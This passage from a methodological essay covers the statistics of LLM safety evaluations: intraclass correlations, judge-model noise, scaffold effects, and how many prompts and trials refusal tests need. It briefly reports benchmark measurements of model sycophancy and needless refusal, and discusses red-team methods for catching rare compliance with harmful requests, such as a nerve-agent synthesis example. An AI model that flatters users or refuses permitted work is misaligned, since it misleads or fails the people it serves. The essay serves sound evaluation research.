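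The interval is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether its 1,000 bootstrap resamples were drawn over cells, seeds or both. If the 16 cells are a fixed list and only the seeds vary, the published means and standard deviations give an interval of roughly 0.94 to 0.96. If the cells are a sample, the F-based interval is about 0.91 to 0.98. The published interval is much closer to the first, so it probably describes these 16 cells and not models in general. Even the wider interval is too narrow for a claim about models, because it treats the 16 cells as independent when they come from only eight models, each appearing twice.

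Part of the 0.949 comes from a difference in difficulty between the two task types rather than from differences between models. Average accuracy was 69% on default reasoning and 85% on linear inheritance, and this gap accounts for about a third of the variance among the 16 cell means. The paper lists every cell's mean and standard deviation, so readers can recalculate the ICC for each task type separately, with and without the two weakest models, Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

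| Cells included | ICC |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.95 |
| Default reasoning, eight models | 0.96 |
| Default reasoning, without the two weakest | 0.87 |
| Linear inheritance, eight models | 0.89 |
| Linear inheritance, without the two weakest | 0.31 |

On linear inheritance, most of the coefficient came from two models that scored about 67%, while the other six scored between 87% and 93%. A score from one set of 30 conversations has a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is too large to rank those six reliably. Leaving out the two low scorers doesn't change the measurement noise, but the remaining models differ less.

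The ICC depends heavily on which units a study compares, so Shoukri, Elkum and Walter (2006), in *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation*, favour the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by the overall mean. Sadhu and colleagues report a version of this ratio for every cell, with values from 3% to 8%. The ratio works well for accuracies of 50% to 90%, but the plain standard deviation is better for failure rates near zero, where dividing by a very small mean makes even a steady model look erratic.

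The DERELAB figures therefore support a narrower conclusion than a reader might draw from the 0.949. The test reliably separates weak models from strong ones, and on default reasoning it also separates most of the strong ones from each other. Readers can work this out only because the paper reports the mean and standard deviation of every cell.

### How often a ranking holds

An evaluator with only a few conditions may care less about the ICC than about whether the conditions would rank in the same order if the test were repeated. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) checked this for one of their own studies. In that study, eight models each listed the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, two to five times per prompt. The score was the overlap between a model's lists for the same prompt, from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (identical lists).

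Sarkar resampled the prompts with replacement 10,000 times, scored all eight models on each resample, and counted how often each model kept its place in the table.

| Place | Model | Prompts | Mean overlap | Kept its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 2 | gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3 | mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 4 | ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
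| 5 | gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 6 | minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 7 | qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

The study can identify the least consistent of the eight models but not the most consistent. The top-ranked model had results for only three prompts, and Sarkar had to discard the roughly 4% of resamples that included none of them. The order in the middle of the table is close to arbitrary. Sarkar suggests dividing the models in such a table into three groups, clearly reproducible, clearly not reproducible and undetermined, with most of these eight in the undetermined group.

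The percentages are a strict measure, since a model that moves by one place counts as having lost its rank even if it is far from the rest of the table. They also treat the eight models as a fixed list and the prompts as a sample. This is sensible for a leaderboard, whose readers want to know about the listed models but will use them on other prompts. The percentages don't describe models outside the table.

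Resampling can't measure uncertainty that comes from the analyst's own choices. Sarkar had collected the data in several rounds, so some combinations of model and prompt had more than one set of results. An analyst could reasonably keep either the results from the round with the larger budget or the earliest results. Most papers wouldn't mention this choice, but with so few prompts per model, switching between the two rules changed the scores of four of the eight models and the ranks of three. It also moved the share of combinations with perfectly repeatable lists from 27.6% to 20.5%.

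Consistency also did not guarantee accuracy. For prompts with known structure, ministral-3:8b found 94% of the marked items and mistral-large-3:675b found 84%, although the larger model was slightly more consistent. The provider had withdrawn four of the eight models by the time of the audit, about ten weeks after the measurements. Sarkar could still re-analyse the results because 293 of the raw outputs had been saved.

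### Clustered errors with few clusters

An evaluator with five system prompts may also want to explain why their scores differ. Suppose the two with the lowest scores, 18 and 26, mention legal liability and the other three don't. The two groups' averages differ by 15.7 points. The claim that mentioning liability reduces harmfulness is about system prompts in general, so the system prompt is the unit of analysis and there are five units.

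| Analysis | Standard error | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pooled trials | 2.6 points | 6.0 | below 0.0001 |
| Clustered by system prompt, normal cutoffs | 4.2 points | 3.8 | 0.0002 |
| t-test on the five means | 5.7 points | 2.8 | 0.07 |

The first row is pseudo-replication. The second uses clustered standard errors, which were nearly right for 40 prompts earlier but are far too optimistic here. With so few clusters, the formula underestimates the true spread. The usual cutoff of 1.96 also assumes that the standard error is known precisely, which is never true with five clusters. The t-test in the last row corrects for both problems. With only three degrees of freedom, its cutoff at the 5% level is 3.18.

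Didenko and colleagues describe this bias in GYROval and cite the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller for a minimum of about 50 clusters. In a study that ranks models, each model is a cluster, and panels of 11 to 20 models give false positives in 8% to 12% of tests at a nominal 5% level. The rates can be calculated for the simplest case, a test of whether the average of several equal-sized clusters is zero. With uncorrected clustered standard errors and a cutoff of 1.96, false positives occur about 15% of the time with five clusters, 11% with eight, 7% with 20 and 6% with 50.

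Analysts should use a small-sample correction and a cutoff from the t distribution, but neither can make up for having few conditions. With five system prompts, only a very large and consistent effect will be significant, so the evaluator may do better to report the five means and present the explanation as a hypothesis to test on new system prompts.

### A sentence to report

A reliability figure for a few conditions is worth reporting if readers can see how little it rests on. For the five system prompts, a suitable sentence would be:

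> We descriptively compared five system prompts on one request, with ten trials each. The mean harmfulness scores were 18, 26, 31, 38 and 44 out of 100, with a within-condition standard deviation of 8. The single-trial ICC(1,1) was 0.60 (95% F-based interval 0.30 to 0.93, treating the system prompts as a sample). We did no significance test on pooled trials.

The form of the ICC belongs in the sentence because the averaged version of the same result is 0.94. Giving the formula also helps, perhaps in an appendix. Krzemińska and colleagues label their coefficients ICC(3,1), but the formula they print uses the within-unit mean square and is the one for ICC(1,1).

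Evaluators must report the numbers of conditions and trials separately, since "50 answers" would not show that there were only five conditions. If the repetitions are new sets of items, as in DERELAB, they should say so. They must also state which claim the interval supports. Evaluators who want to make only the fixed-list claim can report the narrower interval instead, if they state that it applies only to these five system prompts.

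With the means and the standard deviation, readers can recalculate the coefficient, drop an extreme condition or compare the two system prompts they care about. If some conditions vary more than others, each needs its own standard deviation. Sarkar also recommends publishing the output of every run, the date of measurement and, for a ranking, how often each position stayed the same when the prompts were resampled.

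Calling the result descriptive means that it applies only to the conditions in the study and doesn't estimate what would happen under others. A test on the 50 pooled trials could validly show that these five system prompts differ on this one request, but it would undermine that label because many readers would take its tiny p-value as evidence about system prompts in general.

With only two conditions and ten trials in each, an ICC estimate of 0.60 has an interval from 0.14 to more than 0.99. In that case, it is better to leave out the ICC and report the two means and the difference between them, with a standard error.

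## What variation does the coefficient leave out?

An evaluator who samples each prompt 20 times usually keeps everything else the same, including the wording of the prompts, the judge that labels the answers, the model version and the scaffold (the software around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools or checks answers). The ICC then describes how results vary when only the random draws change. It can be close to 1 even if another judge or a slightly different wording would move the failure rate by ten points.

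Repetition also reproduces scoring mistakes, which can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a scoring program that searched each response for a capital letter and treated it as the answer to a multiple-choice question. When a response began with "I can determine that", the program took "I" as the chosen option. This error widened the gap between two agent frameworks to 48 percentage points, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15.

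### Several sources at once

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, deals with several sources of variation together. Each source, such as wordings or judges, is called a facet. In a generalizability study, or G-study, researchers run many combinations of the facets and estimate how much variance comes from each. In a decision study, or D-study, they use those estimates to predict how precise another design would be, such as using two judges instead of one.

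Suppose every prompt comes in several wordings, such as a blunt command and a polite question, and every combination of prompt, wording and judge gets T new trials. A simple model for the score of one trial is

$$Y_{iwjt} = \mu + P_i + W_w + J_j + (PW)_{iw} + (PJ)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{iwjt}$$

Here μ is the overall failure rate and P is how far a prompt's own rate lies from it. W is the amount by which a wording raises or lowers failures on all prompts, and J does the same for a judge. PW allows a wording to have an unusual effect on a particular prompt, and PJ allows a judge to treat a particular prompt unusually. The last term is the random remainder of a single trial. With n prompts, n_w wordings and n_j judges, the variance of the average failure rate is

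$$\frac{\sigma^2_P}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_W}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_J}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PW}}{n\,n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_{PJ}}{n\,n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n\,n_w\,n_j\,T}$$

T appears only in the last term. All trials with the same wording share one value of W, so averaging over more of them does not reduce its contribution.

In an invented example, the variances are 0.100 for prompts, 0.004 for wordings, 0.002 for judges, 0.020 for the interaction between prompt and wording, 0.010 for the interaction between prompt and judge, and 0.074 for trials. They add up to 0.21, the total variance for a failure rate of 30%. Even the small wording variance means that failure rates under different wordings have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

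| Prompts | Wordings | Judges | Trials of each combination | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 8.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 8.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 7.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5.4 points |

An evaluator who used one wording and one judge would not notice any of this. Ten trials of each of 100 prompts would give a single-trial ICC of about 0.64 and a reliability of 0.95 for the ten-trial averages. But if someone repeated the test with another wording and another judge, the expected correlation between the old and new averages would be only 0.73. The standard error computed from the prompt averages would be 3.7 points instead of 8.6.

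Adding prompts makes the interval less trustworthy, because it narrows around an estimate that the choice of one wording and one judge has shifted. With one trial per prompt, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate about 68% of the time with 100 prompts, 28% with 1,000 and 9% with 10,000.

### Intervals that fail more often as data grow

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes this argument with simulations and real data. In the simulation, an evaluator picks one wording, one judge and one temperature at random, then computes the usual confidence interval from the item scores. The interval contains the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000.

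The decline follows from the arithmetic, but its size depends partly on Messing's decision to rescale the variances due to wording, judge and temperature so that each would have a visible effect. In the political ideology ratings on which the simulation was based, the variances for judge and temperature were near zero.

Messing's results on real data are less dramatic. Each data set had 45 combinations of wording, temperature and model. Messing treated each combination as if it were the only one an evaluator had used, and checked whether its interval contained the average over many combinations.

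| Data | Usual interval | Interval allowing for the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classification | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings | 49% | 93% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 93% | 93% |

All the combinations within a data set used the same items, so these figures leave out the variation that comes from sampling different items. The usual interval would therefore perform worse for a claim about new items.

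The MMLU results show that a small share of variance can matter. Messing gave three models 200 questions in five wordings, at three temperatures and with eight repetitions. For a single model, wording's effect on the overall score made up only about 2% of the variance in single answers. Averaging over 200 questions divides most of the remaining variance by 200 but doesn't reduce the wording part. The published variances imply a standard error of about 2.6 points if evaluators ignore wording and 6.0 points if they include it. The usual interval still had 93% coverage because the scores of two of the three models hardly changed with the rewording.

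A language model wrote these wordings as close paraphrases, so Messing regards the estimates as a lower bound. Larger changes can have much larger effects. Messing cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

Anyone who can choose among wordings and judges can exploit the variance that the coefficient leaves out. In a simulation based on the safety data, a developer who tried several configurations and reported the best one improved the reported result by about 6 percentage points without any change in the model's behaviour.

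### Which answers are unsafe depends on the judge

Messing's safety data came from AILuminate, a benchmark with 12 hazard categories. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each answered 36 prompts, and removing three answers left 141 saved ones. Three other language models judged whether each answer was safe, using five versions of the judging instructions at three temperatures, eight times for each combination. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

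The judges called 94% of the answers safe. The variance in their verdicts divided as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Answer and judge in combination | 44.2% |
| Repeated verdicts | 28.5% |
| Differences between answers that all judges share | 22.1% |
| Answer and judging instructions in combination | 4.0% |
| Everything else | 1.2% |

The largest part comes from judges disagreeing about which answers are unsafe. Given these shares, repeated verdicts from one judge under the same instructions would have an ICC of about 0.71, while verdicts from two different judges on the same answers would have a correlation of only about 0.26. An evaluator who used a single judge would mistake most of that judge's peculiarities for real differences between answers.

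Messing's D-study predicts that doubling the number of answers would reduce the variance of the overall safe rate by 39%, while five more repetitions would reduce it by less than 0.1%. Using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance. Compared with a single verdict per answer, three judges and three versions of the instructions would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. The full design would cost about 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 3%.

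The shares are less certain than they look in the table. On the log-odds scale, the combination of answer and judge accounts for 87% of the variance instead of 44%. In a separate sensitivity analysis, it accounted for 24% with the original kind of judge panel and 61% with three of the strongest commercial models as judges. The judge clearly matters in all of these analyses, but an evaluator shouldn't assume the 44% applies to another test.

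The study varied only the wording of the judges' instructions, not the harmful requests, so the small share for "prompt wording" doesn't show that tested models respond alike to rephrased requests. The tested models also answered each prompt only once, so the data don't show how much their answers vary between trials.

### Judge noise inside the within-prompt variance

*The Coin Flip Judge?* kept the answers fixed, so the variation between its 50 trials of each question came entirely from the two judge models.

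When asked which of two answers was better, a judge disagreed with its own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials on average. For over a quarter of the questions, it did so in more than 20% of trials. At temperature zero, the average rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions. Rewording the judging instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

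These figures probably overstate the noise in an ordinary refusal test. The tasks were general ones such as writing and coding, and the two answers were deliberately close in quality. Their order also changed at random, so some reversals may come from a preference for whichever answer appeared first. Deciding whether a model refused is usually easier than choosing between two similar answers, and the judge in Larsen's study rarely gave conflicting labels to identical text.

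Even a modest error rate can distort the picture of the tested model. If the judge's errors are random, the within-prompt variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{within}} = \sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

Suppose a model always fails on 10 of 100 prompts and never fails on the rest. The outcome for each prompt never varies, so the true ICC is 1. Now suppose the judge independently mislabels each answer with 10% probability. The model then appears to fail 90% of the time on those 10 prompts and 10% of the time on the others. The measured failure rate rises from 10% to 18%, the within-prompt variance rises from 0 to 0.09, and the ICC falls to 0.39. Two trials of the same prompt get different labels 18% of the time, so a reader would conclude that the model is erratic.

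The evaluator can find the source of the inconsistency by saving the answers and having the judge label each one twice. In this example, two labels for the same answer would differ 18% of the time, which is as often as labels for two different answers to the prompt, so none of the inconsistency comes from the tested model.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes the problem harder to see, because the judge then tends to make the same mistake on every similar answer. These repeated mistakes look like stable differences between prompts and can raise the ICC. As with the correlated ratings discussed earlier, collecting more verdicts from the same judge can't correct this, though comparing them with other judges' verdicts can at least reveal it.

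Disagreement between judges is also a useful sign of error. Messing compared three judge models with nine human raters on 50 answers about political institutions. The models always matched the human majority on the third of answers where verdicts varied least across judges, instructions and temperatures, but only 55% of the time on the third where verdicts varied most.

### Four benchmarks and four configurations

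Gringras tested whether a model's safety scores change when it works inside a scaffold. Six models from early 2026 answered questions from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras pre-registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan, filing them publicly before collecting the data, but added the sycophancy benchmark later. Gringras collected 62,808 records and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

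In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the first answer. Each changed the pooled rate of safe answers by less than one percentage point from the direct rate of 75.9%. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate calls of the model and combines the results. It lowered the rate by 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

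Much of that drop may be due to the test format. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, the separate calls usually didn't receive the answer options. Restoring the options on two of the benchmarks recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. In a related experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without options, and 33.7% of answers were non-sycophantic with options, compared with 53.3% without. A program scored the answers with options and a judge model scored those without, so the gap reflects both format and scoring.

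The pooled figures also hide opposite effects on different models. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models barely changed. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2. Comparing two models under the same scaffold or wording removes its effect only if it affects both models equally, and map-reduce did not.

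Gringras reports that the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. That comparison makes scaffolds look less important than they are. The benchmarks define a safe answer differently and vary in difficulty, so large differences between them are unsurprising. A seven-point drop under one of four scaffold configurations would account for 0.5% of the variance in single yes-or-no outcomes.

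The study also estimates whether a single combined safety score would separate models reliably. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the general form of this generalizability coefficient. With four scaffolds (s) and four benchmarks (b), it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model},s}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{model},b}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{16}}$$

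The numerator measures how much models differ in general, and the other terms measure how much their relative positions depend on the scaffolds and benchmarks chosen. Gringras found a G of 0.25. The published figures imply that models' general safety levels have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks shifts a model's relative score by about 4.5 points.

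The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88 because the calculation uses only five models. An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a G of exactly zero and concluded that separate reporting was a "mathematical necessity". After Gringras excluded faulty records, the estimate rose to 0.25, and leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58. Based on these data, a combined score could be useless or quite good, and that uncertainty is still a sound reason not to base a release decision on one.

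### One score with several ICCs

The ICC depends on what the researcher repeats, as research on automated interpretability illustrates. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which should respond to some recognisable kind of text. One language model then writes a description of a feature, and another scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

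van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features repeatedly, changing one part of this procedure at a time. The table gives the ICCs for two of their four metrics on Pythia-160M, a small language model. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the feature.

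| What changed between repetitions | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 |

Someone who only rephrased the descriptions could report a simulation reliability of 0.86. But when the researchers drew new passages from the same texts, the features' scores were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. The stable differences in the first row must therefore come largely from the passages that happened to be drawn, not from the features.

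The mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of texts, although the scores of individual features changed a great deal. These changes matter to researchers who select the highest-scoring features for further study, because the ten best features by simulation or detection overlapped between two random draws about as much as chance would predict.

The low ICCs for different collections of texts are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where that explanation is less convincing. Their main finding is that choices of procedure account for more variance than the design of the autoencoder. The comparison favours that conclusion because it adds up four procedural sources and sets the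 total against the design alone. For simulation, though, the draw of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

### When a narrow coefficient is enough

An ICC that covers only repeated trials is still useful if the report states its scope. A company about to release one model version with one system prompt and one scaffold doesn't need to know how the model would behave in a scaffold that nobody will use. Messing's framework allows for this, since it defines the target of measurement for a particular temperature and model and averages only over what could have been sampled differently.

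This defence works better for some facets than for others. A company can fix its scaffold and, for a while, its model version, but it can't fix how users phrase their requests. A judge is fixed during the test, but readers told that 5% of answers were harmful won't usually take that to mean harmful according to one particular judge. The exception is a judge that also runs in the product as a filter, because its verdicts then determine what users see.

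A report could state the scope in one sentence, such as "The single-trial ICC was 0.64 for 100 prompts in one wording, with one judge at temperature zero, no scaffold and the model version of 3 March." An evaluator who wants to claim more can repeat part of the test with a second judge and new wordings. Messing suggests a pilot with 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions, which takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. The pilot can indicate which source of variation is largest, but two wordings are far too few to estimate how much results vary across wordings in general.

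Evaluators should also check that the settings they call fixed really were. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy records labelled as Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Repeated trials would not have revealed the substitution, since the older model could have been just as consistent.

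## How many prompts and how many trials are needed?

An evaluator who can run 400 trials could send 100 prompts four times each, ten prompts 40 times each, or a single prompt 400 times. Using as many prompts as possible gives the best estimate of how often a model fails over the whole range of harmful requests, but only trials of a particular request help to estimate how often that request gets through.

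### Splitting 400 trials

For a claim about prompts in general, the variance of the average failure rate is the between-prompt variance divided by n, the number of prompts, plus the within-prompt variance divided by nT, the total number of trials. If the budget fixes the total number of trials, the second term is constant, and the first shrinks only if the number of prompts grows.

Suppose the failure rate is 10%, the between-prompt variance is 0.075 and the within-prompt variance is 0.015, a fifth as large.

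| Prompts | Trials of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 8.7 points |
| 20 | 20 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2.8 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1.5 points |

The standard error with 100 prompts is 68% lower than with ten, for the same number of trials. Even unlimited trials of the ten prompts would leave it at 8.7 points. If new independent prompts require no extra resources, one response per prompt gives the smallest variance. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. The prompts need to be independent because 400 rewordings of ten requests would do little better than the ten.

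The drawback of running one trial per prompt is that it can't separate the two variances. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat trials on their programming benchmark. Unlimited repetition could narrow the interval for new problems by at most 14% for their median model and 23% for the most variable one. On about 80% of problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation for averaging to remove. The temperature was 0.3, and these limits would probably be higher at the temperatures most chatbots use.

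Repetition helps more when comparing two conditions on the same prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a power analysis before any evaluation (power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists). It gives an example from Miller in which collecting more answers per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ is therefore

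$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,(\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/T)}{\delta^2}$$

where both variances are those of the difference between conditions. In the earlier comparison of two system prompts, they were 0.016 and 0.090. With 40 prompts and 20 trials of each, that test had little more than a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. The next table shows what 80% power would take.

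| Trials of each prompt, per condition | Prompts needed | Total trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 520 | 520 |
| 4 | about 190 | 760 |
| 20 | about 100 | 2,000 |
| Unlimited | about 80 | unlimited |

In each condition, running four trials per prompt instead of one requires 330 fewer prompts but 240 more trials in total. Going from four to 20 trials per prompt requires another 90 fewer prompts but 1,240 more trials.

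### The price of a new prompt

Which row of that table is cheapest depends on what a prompt costs. Someone has to write each one, check that it is really harmful and make sure it doesn't duplicate another. If a new prompt costs c_p and a trial costs c_t, the budget pays for n(c_p + Tc_t). Minimising the variance for a given budget leads to the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}} \times \frac{c_p}{c_t}}$$

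With the variances from the 400-trial example and a prompt that costs as much as 100 trials, the best number of trials per prompt is √(0.2 × 100), which is between four and five. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, five runs per problem would be best if a problem cost about 70 to 90 times as much as a run. The exact number of runs matters little. With five runs, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than with the best design if problems cost ten times as much as that, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

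Evaluators who send each prompt several times might also vary its wording. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding evaluations in a theory of capability, recommends at least three phrasings per question but no repeated sampling of each phrasing, since sampling noise averages out over many questions. Messing used variance estimates from a pilot to reach a similar plan for MMLU, which was to add questions first and new wordings only once all 200 available questions were in use. Reallocating the calls this way roughly halved the error. An ICC calculated across different wordings isn't comparable with one calculated from repeats of an identical prompt.

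### Why some studies want more than ten ratings per item

Research on human ratings appears to contradict this. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. With a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could give a more sensitive test than spreading them over more items.

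Researchers fitted distributions to real ratings of offensive tweets and toxic comments, then simulated the raters and two models to find out how much data a significance test needed to tell the models apart. One model answered exactly as the raters did, and the other had some distortion added.

Whether it was better to add items or responses per item depended on the metric. More responses per item worked better for mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response and the raters' mean response on each item. With 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item. More items worked better for a metric that only counted which model came closer on each item.

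Absolute error behaves this way because noise can't cancel across items. Suppose the raters and the model are each evenly split on whether a comment is toxic. With one response from each per comment, they disagree half the time, so even a perfect model has an average error of 0.5, however many such comments the test contains. With 100 responses from each, the error falls to about 0.06. With few responses, this noise can hide the difference between a good model and a slightly worse one.

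An overall failure rate does not have this problem because it is a plain average, so prompts that happen to fail more often in the sample than their true rate offset prompts that happen to fail less often. The finding therefore does not justify running more than ten trials per prompt when only the overall rate matters. It does apply to statistics that depend on each prompt's own distribution, such as the share of prompts that fail more than 5% of the time.

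*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on categorical ratings, tested totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between one and 500 ratings per item. On each of five data sets, at least one metric could separate the two simulated models with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, nearly always with more than ten per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the advice for practitioners, which is to add items to measure agreement with the majority label and to add raters to measure the range of opinion. For safety evaluators, these studies are most useful for deciding how many people should label each answer. The exact numbers come from simulations in which one model matched the raters perfectly, which no real model does.

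### Missing a rare failure

If a prompt has failure rate p, the chance that T independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)ᵀ. Seeing no failures therefore allows some fairly high failure rates. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a run of T refusals would have only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The approximation is good from about 20 trials upwards.

| Trials of the prompt | Chance of missing a 1% failure | Upper bound after zero failures |
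|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |

A prompt that works more than half the time can still be refused three times in a row. If the prompt asks for something like a synthesis route for a nerve agent, even the 1% bound may be too weak, and 3,000 trials without a failure would only lower it to 0.1%. Testing other prompts doesn't lower the bound for this one.

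If the evaluator doesn't yet know which prompts are dangerous and new prompts are available, spreading the trials across more prompts is never worse for finding a first failure. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a failure and the rest never do. Sending 300 prompts once each has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, while sending three prompts 100 times each has a 3% chance. If every prompt instead produces a failure 1% of the time, both designs have a 95% chance of finding one.

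A sensible design is then to send many prompts a few times each and retest the ones that fail. The failure rates of the retested prompts should be estimated from the new trials alone, because selecting prompts that failed makes their first results overstate the rate. If 1,000 prompts each fail 1% of the time and the evaluator sends each one three times, about 30 will fail at least once, giving each of those an observed rate of at least one in three. In another hundred trials of each, most would fail about 1% of the time. The extra trials shouldn't be counted individually in the overall average, because that would give the retested prompts too much weight.

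Software can make this choice trial by trial. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a greedy method for estimating how many prompts have a rate above some threshold. It sends each new trial to a prompt whose position relative to the threshold is still uncertain. On JailbreakBench, with a threshold of 95%, the method had tried only 26% of the prompts after an average of one trial per prompt, 51% after two, and all of them by four. Stopping early is risky because the estimate for an untried prompt comes entirely from the prior assumption.

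### How the advice in *The Instability of Safety* changed

Larsen gives the most direct advice on trials for refusal tests. The study, described earlier, ran 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, on four models with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Averaged over the models, the share of prompts with more than one verdict across the five seeds was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. (The paper's conclusion gives 9.5% and 19.6%, which don't match its own table.)

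Larsen originally recommended a flat three trials per prompt. In the latest version, from 2026, Larsen recommends one trial at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when the test mixes temperatures. The conclusion of that version still contains the outdated advice to run at least three.

The new numbers are based on how often a few trials agree with a prompt's most common verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single trial agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 90.3% at temperature 1.0 and 92.5% with all temperatures combined. Three trials reached about 95% at the higher temperatures, below Larsen's 97% target.

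These percentages are somewhat too high, because the trial being checked also helped to decide the majority. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a prompt, a new trial will match any fixed verdict half the time, but in a set of five trials, an average of 69% will match the set's own majority. Five trials per temperature are also too few to show how many more would be needed. The advice also rests on one model. "Three at low temperatures" may not be enough for Qwen3 8B, which gave mixed verdicts on 17.6% of prompts at temperature 0.3, slightly more than Llama did at 0.7.

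A bigger limitation is that agreement with the majority verdict is a poor measure of whether a test catches rare failures. If the model answers a harmful prompt 10% of the time, the majority of three trials will be a refusal in 97% of tests. That verdict correctly describes what the model usually does, but 73% of tests will contain no failure. Larsen's numbers suit an evaluator who wants to classify prompts as refused or answered. They are too small for finding out whether the model ever answers a prompt, and larger than necessary for estimating an average over 876 prompts.

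Larsen's significance test for the effect of temperature avoids pseudo-replication of trials by first reducing each prompt's five trials at a temperature to one stability score, the share that agree with the most common verdict. The published test statistic (396.81) and effect size (0.038) together imply about 3,500 rows, which matches 876 prompts times four models, not the 70,080 single answers. The rows are not fully independent, because every prompt appears once for each model. In the worst case, where all four models behaved identically, the statistic should be about 99, still well above the 7.8 cutoff for significance at the 5% level.

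### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

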